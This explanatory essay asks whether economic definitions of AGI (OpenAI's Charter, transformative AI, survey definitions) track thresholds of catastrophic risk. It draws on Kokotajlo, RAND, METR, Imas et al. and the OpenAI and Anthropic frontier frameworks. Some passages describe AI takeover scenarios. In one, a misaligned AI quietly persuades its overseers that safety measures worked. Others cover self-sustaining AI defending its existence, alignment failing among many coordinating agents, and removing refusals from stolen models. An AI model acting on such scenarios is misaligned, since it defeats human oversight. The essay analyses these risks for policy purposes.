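# Whether economic thresholds for AGI track thresholds of catastrophic risk

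## What are economic thresholds and thresholds of catastrophic risk?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. There is no agreed test for it. Many of the people who want one, including investors, forecasters and AI companies, measure it economically, by how much paid work the system could do or how much profit or growth it produces. People who worry about catastrophe instead ask at what level of ability an AI system could cause, or help someone cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic, a long failure of power grids, or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

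AI may not reach economic thresholds and thresholds of catastrophic risk at the same time. A model that has displaced hardly any workers might still be able to help somebody kill a great many people, so a government that waits for economic signs before it acts may act too late. It is also possible that a model could do most of the world's office work and be safe. A government that treated its economic effects as a sign of danger could then waste a lot of money and goodwill guarding against a threat that isn't there.

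An economic threshold is a level of AI performance or effect, measured in work, output, profit or growth. A risk threshold is a level of AI capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe, or materially help cause one, if nothing prevented it.

### The economic definitions

The best-known economic threshold is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Where this threshold falls depends on whether one measures "most economically valuable work" by tasks, occupations, hours or wages, and whether one includes manual work.

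OpenAI has since used the word more loosely. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had one) and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". So someone who announces that AGI is here may not have the Charter's condition in mind.

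Transformative AI is a threshold defined by AI's effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky used the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often express this as a number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives one common choice as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would raise the yearly growth of gross world product (GWP, the world's total yearly output) from roughly 3 per cent to roughly 30. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists two more definitions based on effect, which are 100 billion dollars of profit and world growth of 10 per cent a year. No laboratory could check any of these thresholds by testing a model,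 because they depend on profits or growth that can be measured only after the AI has been sold.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two other terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour applies the same idea to occupations, and is reached when someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey, sets a lower bar. Machines need only do better than the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of the tasks in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up current occupations, and they don't have to be cheaper.

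Because high-level machine intelligence must do the work "more cheaply" than people, a system that outperforms lawyers but costs ten times as much per case would not qualify, though it could count towards OpenAI's definition.

Small differences in wording also change the forecasts, sometimes by decades. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The first question was about tasks and the second about occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap should not exist. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it, but they suspect a framing effect. They also suggest that some respondents pictured firms adopting the machines, although the question asked them to consider only feasibility.

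### Being able to do the work, and doing it

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that this confusion combines. In the first, a system has the capability, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, deployment, firms build the capability into products and workflows that many people use. In the third, the onset of societal transformation, the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

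Even the first stage is hard to date. Researchers often measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. This works for tasks that researchers can set and grade, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can show whether a model has the broad, real-world capabilities that people worry about most.

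It is unclear how long the later stages will take. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a capable enough AI system might help deploy itself. The example of electricity therefore shows only that a long delay is possible.

"Can do most work" and "does most work" are in any case different thresholds, and price alone is enough to separate them. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) contains a simple formal model of this. Capability grows exponentially, $A(t) = A_0 e^{gt}$, and the cost of replacing a person on a given task falls as capability rises. A firm has no reason to switch until that cost has come down to the wage. If this happens at capability $A_w$, the date of the switch is

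$$t_w = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{A_w}{A_0}.$$

Suppose the system could already do the task at some lower capability $A_f$, but at a higher cost. The wait between when the system can do the task and when it is used for it is then $\frac{1}{g}\ln(A_w/A_f)$. As a hypothetical example, if capability doubles every year and the switch becomes profitable only at four times the capability at which the task became feasible, the wait is two years. The equation includes only capability and wages, but licensing rules, liability, and a developer's decision to keep a strong model to itself would all lengthen the wait.

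The Charter's definition could refer to what systems can do or to what they are actually doing. Sarma and colleagues read it as a claim about capability. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against several families of definition. The result was undecided for the economic family because there was too little evidence that AI was substituting for labour, which is a test of what systems are doing. (The work is a preprint in which one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, but the ambiguity in the Charter's definition is visible without relying on those scores.) Sarma and colleagues are themselves inconsistent about this distinction, because their summary describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment while the survey question contains the opposite instruction.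 This may be a drafting error, since language models drafted most of that report's prose and people checked it.

### Capability, probability and harm

A risk threshold concerns what a system could do "if nothing prevented it". A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen has crossed the threshold even if it runs on one locked server and nobody ever asks it to. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools available. A model that repeats what a textbook already contains gives little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

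Whether a catastrophe is likely is a separate matter. Crudely,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \approx P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{attempt gets past safeguards}) \times P(\text{success}),$$

where the attempt may come from a person or from the AI system itself. Capability enters mainly through the last factor, although a more capable system may also tempt more people to try and may be better at getting round safeguards. The product can change a great deal while the model stays exactly as it was. If thieves copy the model and strip out its refusals, the middle factor jumps. If governments build defences that work against any pathogen, which is one of the measures Altman calls for, the last factor falls. Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to take account of this. They would ask whether a new capability meaningfully alters the existing balance, for instance between attackers and defenders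 in cybersecurity, and not only whether it exists.

Harm that has already occurred is the easiest of these things to count, but it is the worst one to wait for. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the chance of a rare one. People could also pass a point of no return, losing most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, before anyone has been hurt.

It is easy to mistakenly compare AI's effects on society with its capabilities. Suppose an economist finds that AI has barely changed employment, and a biologist finds that a model can coach a novice through a dangerous protocol. These findings don't show that danger comes first, because the economist measured societal change while the biologist measured capability, and the same model might well be able to do most office work too. To learn whether the abilities arrive together, one has to compare the model's economic and dangerous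 capabilities. Comparing economic effects with dangerous capabilities can still be useful for choosing a trigger (an observable event that, by prior decision, sets off a safeguard, duty or policy), because employment and growth figures are what officials have available. Sarma and colleagues accept this mismatch and use different triggers for different policies. They argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it, while labour and education policy can wait for changes in the economy.

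### Separate names for separate thresholds

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) avoids some of the confusion by giving each kind of strategically important AI a separate name. Its list is below, with a column that shows whether each kind marks an economic, risk or purely cognitive threshold.

| Name | What the system can do | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic | Risk |
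| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure | Risk |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources, defend its existence | Risk |
| AGI | Match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of thinking | Cognitive |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, producing markedly better AI | Risk, indirectly |
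| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human thinking in virtually every domain of interest | Cognitive |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more affordably, so that human labour is economically obsolete | Economic |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that some of these "can arrive before or after AGI", and they deliberately define AGI without economic criteria. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, so profit is a poor sign of general ability. They score AGI on ten cognitive abilities with equal weight. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Such an uneven profile makes the order of the list uncertain, because a system can be very strong in the few abilities that one kind of harm requires and very weak at something that every office job requires.

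Not all the entries match the risk thresholds that matter in practice. Pandemic AI has to produce the pathogen as well as design it. A model that only gave a trained person the missing steps would not qualify, but it could still materially help cause a catastrophe. Self-Sustaining AI is close to what other researchers call autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains the means to run, copies itself and keeps operating without human help, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't include copying in their definition. Replacement AI, the only economic entry, again mixes "can" and "does" by combining a level of performance with the obsolescence that is supposed to follow from it.

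Recursive AI is harder to classify. Research automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, doesn't kill anyone directly, but it counts as a risk because the systems it produces could be far more capable and could arrive faster than anyone is ready for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a threshold in its safety policy. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But the share of research that AI does is also a measure of work, so this threshold looks like an economic one for a single, very small industry. An AI system could cross it without any change in the rest of the labour market.

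### What it would mean for one threshold to track the other

Let $t_E$ be the date on which AI crosses an economic threshold and $t_R$ the date on which it crosses a risk threshold. The economic threshold tracks the risk threshold if the two dates are close together, or if one reliably precedes the other by a known interval, so that one can serve as a proxy for the other. For example, if dangerous capability reliably came two years after AI could do half of all office work, the office-work threshold would be an excellent trigger, with at least two years of lead time (the time between a trigger and the harm it is meant to prevent).

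Catastrophic risk may arrive before AI reaches an economic threshold for AGI. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to expect this order for research automation. AI research is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have both a strong motive to automate it and unmatched data on how they do it. If the risk does come first, a trigger set at the economic threshold for AGI would go off too late. A lower economic milestone might still work, but only for someone who knew how far it was from the danger.

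A system may cross an economic threshold before it crosses a threshold of catastrophic risk. Sarma and colleagues describe a system that excels at many kinds of cognitive work, and so meets an economic definition of AGI, but lacks the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns. Such a system could still help a person with harmful goals, so it stays below the risk threshold only if it also lacks dangerous skills. Refusing to use those skills isn't enough, because refusal is a safeguard that makes harm less likely but leaves the capability unchanged.

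AI may also reach both thresholds at the same time, most plausibly if both depend on the same general ability. METR traces the severe risks of AGI to its "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, including malicious goals", and a system that can do nearly every expert's job can presumably do a virologist's. But METR adds that systems short of AGI could pose the same risks to a lesser degree, so some of the danger could come before the economic threshold.

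There may also be no stable order in which models reach economic and risk thresholds. A developer that trains its models heavily on code might get offensive cyber skill early, while one that filters biology out of its training data might get a model that does office work well but knows little about viruses. Models might become capable of cyberattacks before they can automate office work and of autonomous replication only afterward, and the next generation might reverse that order. If so, officials couldn't use even perfect economic measurements to predict when the dangerous capabilities would arrive.

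## Why would the two thresholds come together or apart?

Forecasters often date the arrival of powerful AI by when it speeds up the growth of gross world product (GWP). In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He thought the point of no return for preventing an AI catastrophe, the date he cared about, could easily come years before growth speeds up.

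### Two sets of capabilities and two delays

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of AI. He considers other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, and thinks it unlikely that any of them will transform the world economy within twenty years or so. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI acquires a certain set of capabilities. (By this he means growth of about 9 per cent a year or more.)

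Like an economic threshold, a point of no return would be an effect of AI that follows some set of capabilities after some delay. But the capabilities may be different, and the delay may be shorter or longer. According to Kokotajlo, anyone who expects the two events to come together has the burden of showing both that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the two delays are similar.

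The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let $c_G$ be the date on which AI acquires the capabilities that can speed up growth, and $\ell_G$ the delay before growth responds. Let $c_N$ and $\ell_N$ be the same quantities for the point of no return. The number of years by which faster growth comes after the point of no return is

$$(c_G + \ell_G) - (c_N + \ell_N) = (c_G - c_N) + (\ell_G - \ell_N),$$

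and a negative result means that growth speeds up first. As an invented example, suppose AI acquires the growth-producing capabilities two years before the dangerous ones. If growth takes ten years to respond and the point of no return takes only one, growth speeds up seven years too late to serve as a warning.

The four uncertain quantities in the formula aren't independent, so a gap close to zero wouldn't have to be a coincidence. For example, a breakthrough in general reasoning would bring both $c_G$ and $c_N$ forward and might leave the difference between them much the same. If the same abilities lie behind both events, someone could have good reason to expect them close together even with no idea when either will happen.

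Kokotajlo says that his arguments aren't conclusive, and that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or even years later. He takes this as support for his main claim, that the two are only loosely connected. In a later review of the essay, he went further and wrote that the point of no return will probably come first.

### How the point of no return could come first

Kokotajlo's essay lists eight kinds of scenario, plus a ninth entry for possibilities he hasn't thought of. Several rely on the dangerous skills being easier to develop. Winning at politics or war, for example, might take less skill than automating much of the world's work. Kokotajlo thinks even less skill could be enough, because an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend would not have to seize power openly. It might only have to persuade the people in charge that the method used to make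 it safe had worked, and that those who wanted more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying this already, so it would only have to support them.

Other scenarios depend on cost. New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace office workers, but it could still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist.

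Catastrophic risk could also arrive before rapid growth, because a takeover might take less time than speeding up the whole economy. Firms would have to design new products and robots, test them and build the factories, often while competing with established companies behind high barriers to entry. Cortés, by comparison, conquered Mexico in two years. Growth could also stay slow if rival superpowers kept their best AI for themselves, or if research moved so fast that far more dangerous systems existed before firms had finished deploying the earlier, useful ones.

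People could also bring about the point of no return with weaker AI. A company that dismissed the risks might use its own models to win the public argument about them, or persuasive AI might damage public reasoning so badly that governments could no longer deal with the problem. Kokotajlo adds that destruction may be easier than growth. He says that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can accelerate world growth. The claim about dozens of actors is doubtful, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and experts disagree about whether even a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe.

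A long list of scenarios doesn't show that any of them is likely, and someone could write an equally long list in which growth comes first. Not all of the scenarios are relevant to AGI in the economic sense, either. If superpowers hoard their AI, or factories take years to build, growth comes late, but AI may already be able to outperform people at most work well before the point of no return. In those cases OpenAI's Charter definition, read as a claim about capability, would have served as a warning when GWP did not. Only the scenarios in which dangerous skills are easier to develop put the danger before that capability. The expensive strategist falls in between, because it would meet a definition based on performance but fail one that requires AI to be cheaper than people.

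Kokotajlo also argues that growth is a bad signal whether or not the important skills are closely related. If they are, AI goes quickly from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything, and growth speeds up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If they aren't, the skills that drive growth could come before or after the dangerous ones. But in the first case the economic and dangerous *capabilities* do arrive together, so a laboratory could learn roughly when its model became dangerous by testing whether AI can do most work, though it wouldn't get much lead time.

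### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. For many colonized peoples, something like a point of no return had passed more than a century before anyone could have seen a change in world growth.

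The example fits his premises well because the conquests and the growth came from different sets of capabilities. Ships, navigation and guns produced the conquests, while steam engines and factories produced the growth. But it is a single case, and he warns against relying on it heavily, partly because it is unclear what in it would correspond to a failure to control AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who uses growth rates to describe how quickly AI takes off, objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously. One weakness is that world output combines all countries, so growth can speed up in the leading ones long before it shows in the total. Parts of Europe were probably already growing unusually fast by 1700, so an official watching the most advanced economies would have had an earlier signal than one watching world output.

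### More ways to be useful than to be dangerous

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a slightly different version of the essay, Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that GWP, despite its faults, is concrete and easy to measure. He replies that he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. Another is that profitable uses of AI will surely appear before the danger does, so one could track the value of AI companies. He agrees that this would be a significantly better measure than GWP.

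A more serious objection is that AI may be able to cause a point of no return in several ways, but it can be economically useful in many more, so we should expect at least some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that a few useful skills aren't enough to speed up the whole economy, which would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks. He supposes that the share is 30 per cent and says that, by then, it wouldn't be crazy to think AI had also automated enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

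Whether this reply works depends on how many tasks a catastrophe requires. A toy model, purely illustrative, makes the dependence visible. Suppose AI has mastered a share $p$ of all tasks, and whether it has mastered one task is independent of whether it has mastered another. Suppose also that there are $m$ separate pathways to catastrophe, and that each requires all of its $k$ tasks. The chance that AI can complete a given pathway is $p^k$, so the chance that it can complete at least one is

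$$1-(1-p^k)^m.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the chance is about 2 per cent for three pathways with four tasks each, and about 61 per cent for ten pathways with two tasks each.

The independence assumption matters just as much. If all the tasks on a pathway depend on the same ability, AI masters them together or not at all. Each pathway is then equivalent to a single task, and the chance that AI masters at least one of three pathways is $1-(1-0.3)^3$, or about 66 per cent.

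| Arrangement of the dangerous tasks | Chance of danger when AI has mastered 30% of tasks | When it has mastered 50% | Share of tasks at which the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pathways, 4 independent tasks each | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 10 pathways, 2 independent tasks each | 61% | 94% | 26% |
| 3 pathways, tasks on each mastered together | 66% | 88% | 21% |

"Most economically valuable work" corresponds very roughly to the 50 per cent column. In the first row, AI would probably reach the economic threshold before the risk threshold, and in the other two it would probably reach the risk threshold first. So the order depends on how many skills a catastrophe needs and how those skills cluster. Knowing that useful tasks outnumber dangerous ones isn't enough to determine it.

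Four tasks is probably too few for most real catastrophes. If each of ten pathways required ten independent tasks, AI would have to master about 76 per cent of all tasks before danger was as likely as not. But uplift can be dangerous long before a model could carry out an attack alone, because the person it helps may already be able to do some of the tasks. A trained biologist who can do three of the four tasks on a pathway needs help with only one, which has the same effect in the formula as cutting $k$ from four to one.

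The toy model also treats dangerous tasks as a random sample of all tasks, which they aren't. If three pathways each had four tasks, all involving software, and AI had mastered 80 per cent of software tasks but only 30 per cent of tasks overall, the chance of danger would be about 79 per cent rather than 2 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 per cent refers to tasks that firms have automated. Adoption takes time, so the share that AI *could* do by then would be higher.

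Nobody knows how strongly skills cluster in AI. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether an AI system that is superb at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, can then learn nearly everything else far more easily, or whether developers must put great effort into each field separately. He bets on separate effort. If he is right, catastrophes that need many different skills are further off than progress in coding suggests. But Hanson allows that one AI system far ahead of the others at the military and security side of coding could upset the balance of power, and that path to catastrophe requires very few kinds of skill.

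### Why the economy responds slowly

Weak growth figures are poor evidence that AI has limited capabilities, because a new technology usually needs other investments before it raises output. Early electrified factories often just replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old layout. Productivity took decades to rise, largely because the big gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a major new technology may at first even reduce output, productivity and employment while firms pay to restructure.

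Firms have similar work to do with AI. A reader of Hanson's post imagines using AI to rewrite shared software to run three times faster. His colleagues might well reject the new code, because they would have to understand it, check it, and trust the AI system that wrote it. Hanson expects that even an explosive improvement in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through most of the economy. Similarly, in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to proceed only as fast as people and institutions can adapt.

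Christiano expects less delay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still thinks that growth will speed up before the point of no return, because firms will develop AI products far faster than they developed earlier kinds of product. They could deploy a system, and it could affect the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better system existed. The history of electricity can't resolve this disagreement about $\ell_G$, because dynamos, unlike software, couldn't be downloaded.

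Bottlenecks limit output even after firms adopt AI. Many products need several kinds of work, and a shortage of one kind reduces the value of the rest. Körding and Marinescu apply this to physical work in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. AI can perhaps write a perfect lesson plan, but pupils still benefit from a teacher in the room, so each improvement in the plan is worth less than the last.

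A formula from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, shows how severe a bottleneck can be. These three researchers at Google DeepMind model a firm whose output depends on two skills, coding ($y_1$) and writing ($y_2$). They define its competence as the harmonic mean of the two,

$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}.$$

If competence is the harmonic mean of a worker's skill scores, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8. If AI made her ten times better at coding, her competence would rise only to about 1.98, and further gains in coding could never raise it past 2. Doubling her writing score instead would raise it to about 3.3. A model can therefore improve greatly on a coding benchmark while adding very little to what a firm produces.

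The same formula explains how a group of people can outperform an AI system that is better than each of them. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse scores. As a team, they average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5. An AI system that scored 4 in both would be more than twice as competent as either person but, given equal coordination, would still produce less per worker than the pair. It might still cost less for the same output if copies were cheap enough.

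### The coordination threshold

Imas and colleagues think that another ability, coordination, may matter more for economic transformation. As a firm grows, its workers can specialise, but they also spend more time in meetings, lose information in handovers and start to pursue their own interests. In the paper's worked example, a firm whose average coordination score is $\bar y_*$ has the highest output per worker at a size of

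$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-\bar y_*} - 1.$$

At a score of 0.75, which the example assigns to ordinary workers, the best firm size is six people. At 0.9 it would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small improvement near the threshold could suddenly lead giant AI firms to replace many small human ones.

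The paper calls AI "minimal AGI" when it at least matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination, but doesn't beat the best person at every task and stays below the coordination threshold. It calls AI supercompetent if it beats everyone at every task without crossing that threshold, supercooperative if it crosses the threshold without beating everyone at every task, and artificial superintelligence if it does both. AI could therefore reach what many people would call AGI, or even supercompetence, without the dramatic economic change that crossing the coordination threshold would bring. The accompanying essay, Imas, Koh and Legg's *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), presents coordination as the missing trigger for that change.

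Today's AI agents seem to coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which systems made of several language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and others in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also think poor coordination helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little, and point to lean startups and steady demand for experienced managers as evidence. Slow adoption would explain much of the same evidence. They also stress that their scenarios are outcomes of a model, not forecasts.

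Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure, so an official who watched only unemployment would probably notice even the economic change late.

Coordination among AI agents could bring the economic and risk thresholds closer together or move them further apart, depending on how many agents a catastrophe requires. If one capable agent can do serious harm, poor coordination delays the economic threshold but not the risk threshold. But if a catastrophe requires thousands of agents to act together, as an AI takeover might, the same advance that lets AI run giant firms could also make it dangerous. Agents that coordinate well might also not serve the developer's purposes. Imas and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, with roughly 1,200 agents, as an example of how alignment can break down in a large group.

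### Why harm may be slow too

Kokotajlo assumes in some of his scenarios that $\ell_N$, the delay before the point of no return, is short. It might be longer for several reasons. Much practical knowledge is hard to put into words, and a person who has read perfect instructions for growing a virus may still ruin the culture for months. Attackers also need equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell them. Even a brilliant AI military planner has to work through soldiers, supply lines and officials who may not trust its advice.

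Attackers adopt technology slowly too. A terrorist group or an army also has habits and internal politics, and probably has fewer good engineers than a bank. But growth depends on what the typical firm does, while harm may depend on whoever moves fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that any organisation has a 5 per cent chance of learning to use a new AI capability well within a year. About one firm in twenty would then be using it after a year, which would have little effect on growth. If ten groups wanted to use it for an attack, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of learning how, the chance that at least one had learned by then would be about 40 per cent.

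Defenders can lengthen the delay by finding and repairing weaknesses first. Hanson thinks AI with extraordinary coding skill would be much less of a problem if many companies sold similar abilities to most customers. That would help only if customers used those abilities. Hospitals and water companies are among the slower adopters of new software, and the same slowness that delays economic growth would leave them exposed for longer.

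These delays vary a lot between kinds of harm. An attack on software needs no laboratory and can spread in hours, while a biological attack requires physical work. The delays are also no reason to put off adding safeguards, because the delay after $c_N$ is the time that remains to prevent the harm.

### If catastrophe requires work in bulk

Kokotajlo's expensive strategist is dangerous because it has to succeed only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) start from a different view of the danger in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges defined AGI as AI that could quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. The judges said their real interest was existential risk.

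Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the usual catastrophe scenarios into two groups. In one, a superintelligent system performs an exceptional task once, such as designing a virus or a nanorobot that wipes out humanity. The cost of ordinary work is irrelevant here, because such a thing has no economic use and needs to be built only once. In the other, AI endangers civilisation by doing a huge amount of ordinary work, for example by displacing human labour or filling the world with robots. They took the contest's judges to be worried about the second group, and concluded that AI would have to be deployed at scale before the danger arose. They present this as their interpretation of the contest, not as proof that the second group is more dangerous.

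If they are right about the danger, the economic and risk thresholds share most of their requirements. AI would need cheap computing, good robots and enormous numbers of chips to reach either one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16 per cent chance that the cost of running AGI would fall below 25 dollars an hour by 2043, even if the necessary algorithms existed, and a 0.4 per cent chance that all their conditions would be met by then. Those estimates are from 2023 and may be far too low, but a delay in making AI cheap would also delay the danger from running it in bulk.

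Cost can separate the two thresholds by years if a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level system costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought, 400 times the maximum price in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's economic threshold. If the cost halved every six months, it would take a little over four years to fall that far. Throughout those years, someone who could afford the system could use it to harm their enemies, even though it would be too expensive for most office work.

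Bulk work might not show up in ordinary economic statistics either. A government could put millions of AI workers into a secret weapons programme, or an AI company could use them all for its own research, while other firms kept hiring as usual. Someone who accepts the bulk-work view would still have to measure how much work AI does inside armies and AI companies, as well as in the open market.

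## Can AI help with weapons and cyberattacks before it can do most jobs?

Weapons and cyberattacks are the clearest examples of how AI could contribute to a catastrophe without doing large amounts of ordinary work. If a model helps one group make one pathogen, the outcome doesn't depend on whether it can also keep accounts or run a warehouse.

### What the attackers already know

Let $R$ be the set of skills an attack requires, $H$ the skills the attackers already have, and $M$ the skills a model can supply. On paper, the attackers have what they need once

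$$R \subseteq H \cup M,$$

which means that every required skill comes either from them or from the model. The economic threshold in OpenAI's Charter concerns $M$ alone, and $M$ has to cover most paid work. A model that supplies the one skill a group lacks therefore completes the set, even if it is useless for everything else.

To help with a weapon or cyberattack, an AI model has to be very good at the one skill the attackers lack. That skill is usually rare, because attackers can learn common skills or recruit people who have them. A model with a little ability in every occupation wouldn't provide it.

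Part of the gap between the two thresholds comes from how people define them. The uplift threshold is met when AI can help people carry out an attack, while the Charter's is met only when AI can replace people in most jobs. An economic threshold based on helping with most jobs would be met much earlier. The difference still matters in practice, because attackers can cause the harm with AI that only helps them.

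The formula overstates how much the model helps, because advice is much less useful to people who can't tell when it is wrong. $H$ therefore has to include enough knowledge to catch the model's mistakes. The same model could be dangerous in the hands of a trained biologist and nearly useless to a beginner.

### A narrow model with a dangerous use

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at a small company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoided molecules that were likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

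This software could do little except propose and score molecules. It probably had no measurable effect on employment, even among chemists.

But its results were only predictions. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a high toxicity score doesn't show that a molecule is stable, that anyone could produce it, or that it would work as a weapon. A group that wants a nerve agent can already read about several, and its main difficulty is making one. The exercise is good evidence that an extremely narrow model can have a dangerous use, but much weaker evidence that this model had crossed a risk threshold, because a list of candidates may hardly help an attacker.

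### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

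Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. In its model reports, Anthropic calls the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the threshold for novel ones CB-2. The table gives the key wording of each level and the main models that the companies have placed there.

| Level | What the model can do | Models placed there |
|---|---|---|
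| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | ChatGPT agent (2025), as a precaution |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, with equipment attached, "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat with nobody's help | None known |
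| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), as a precaution; GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided; or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra |
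| Anthropic CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, among others, largely by default |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now forms "the primary barrier to novel development of chemical and biological weapons" | None; Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near the border |

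(A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

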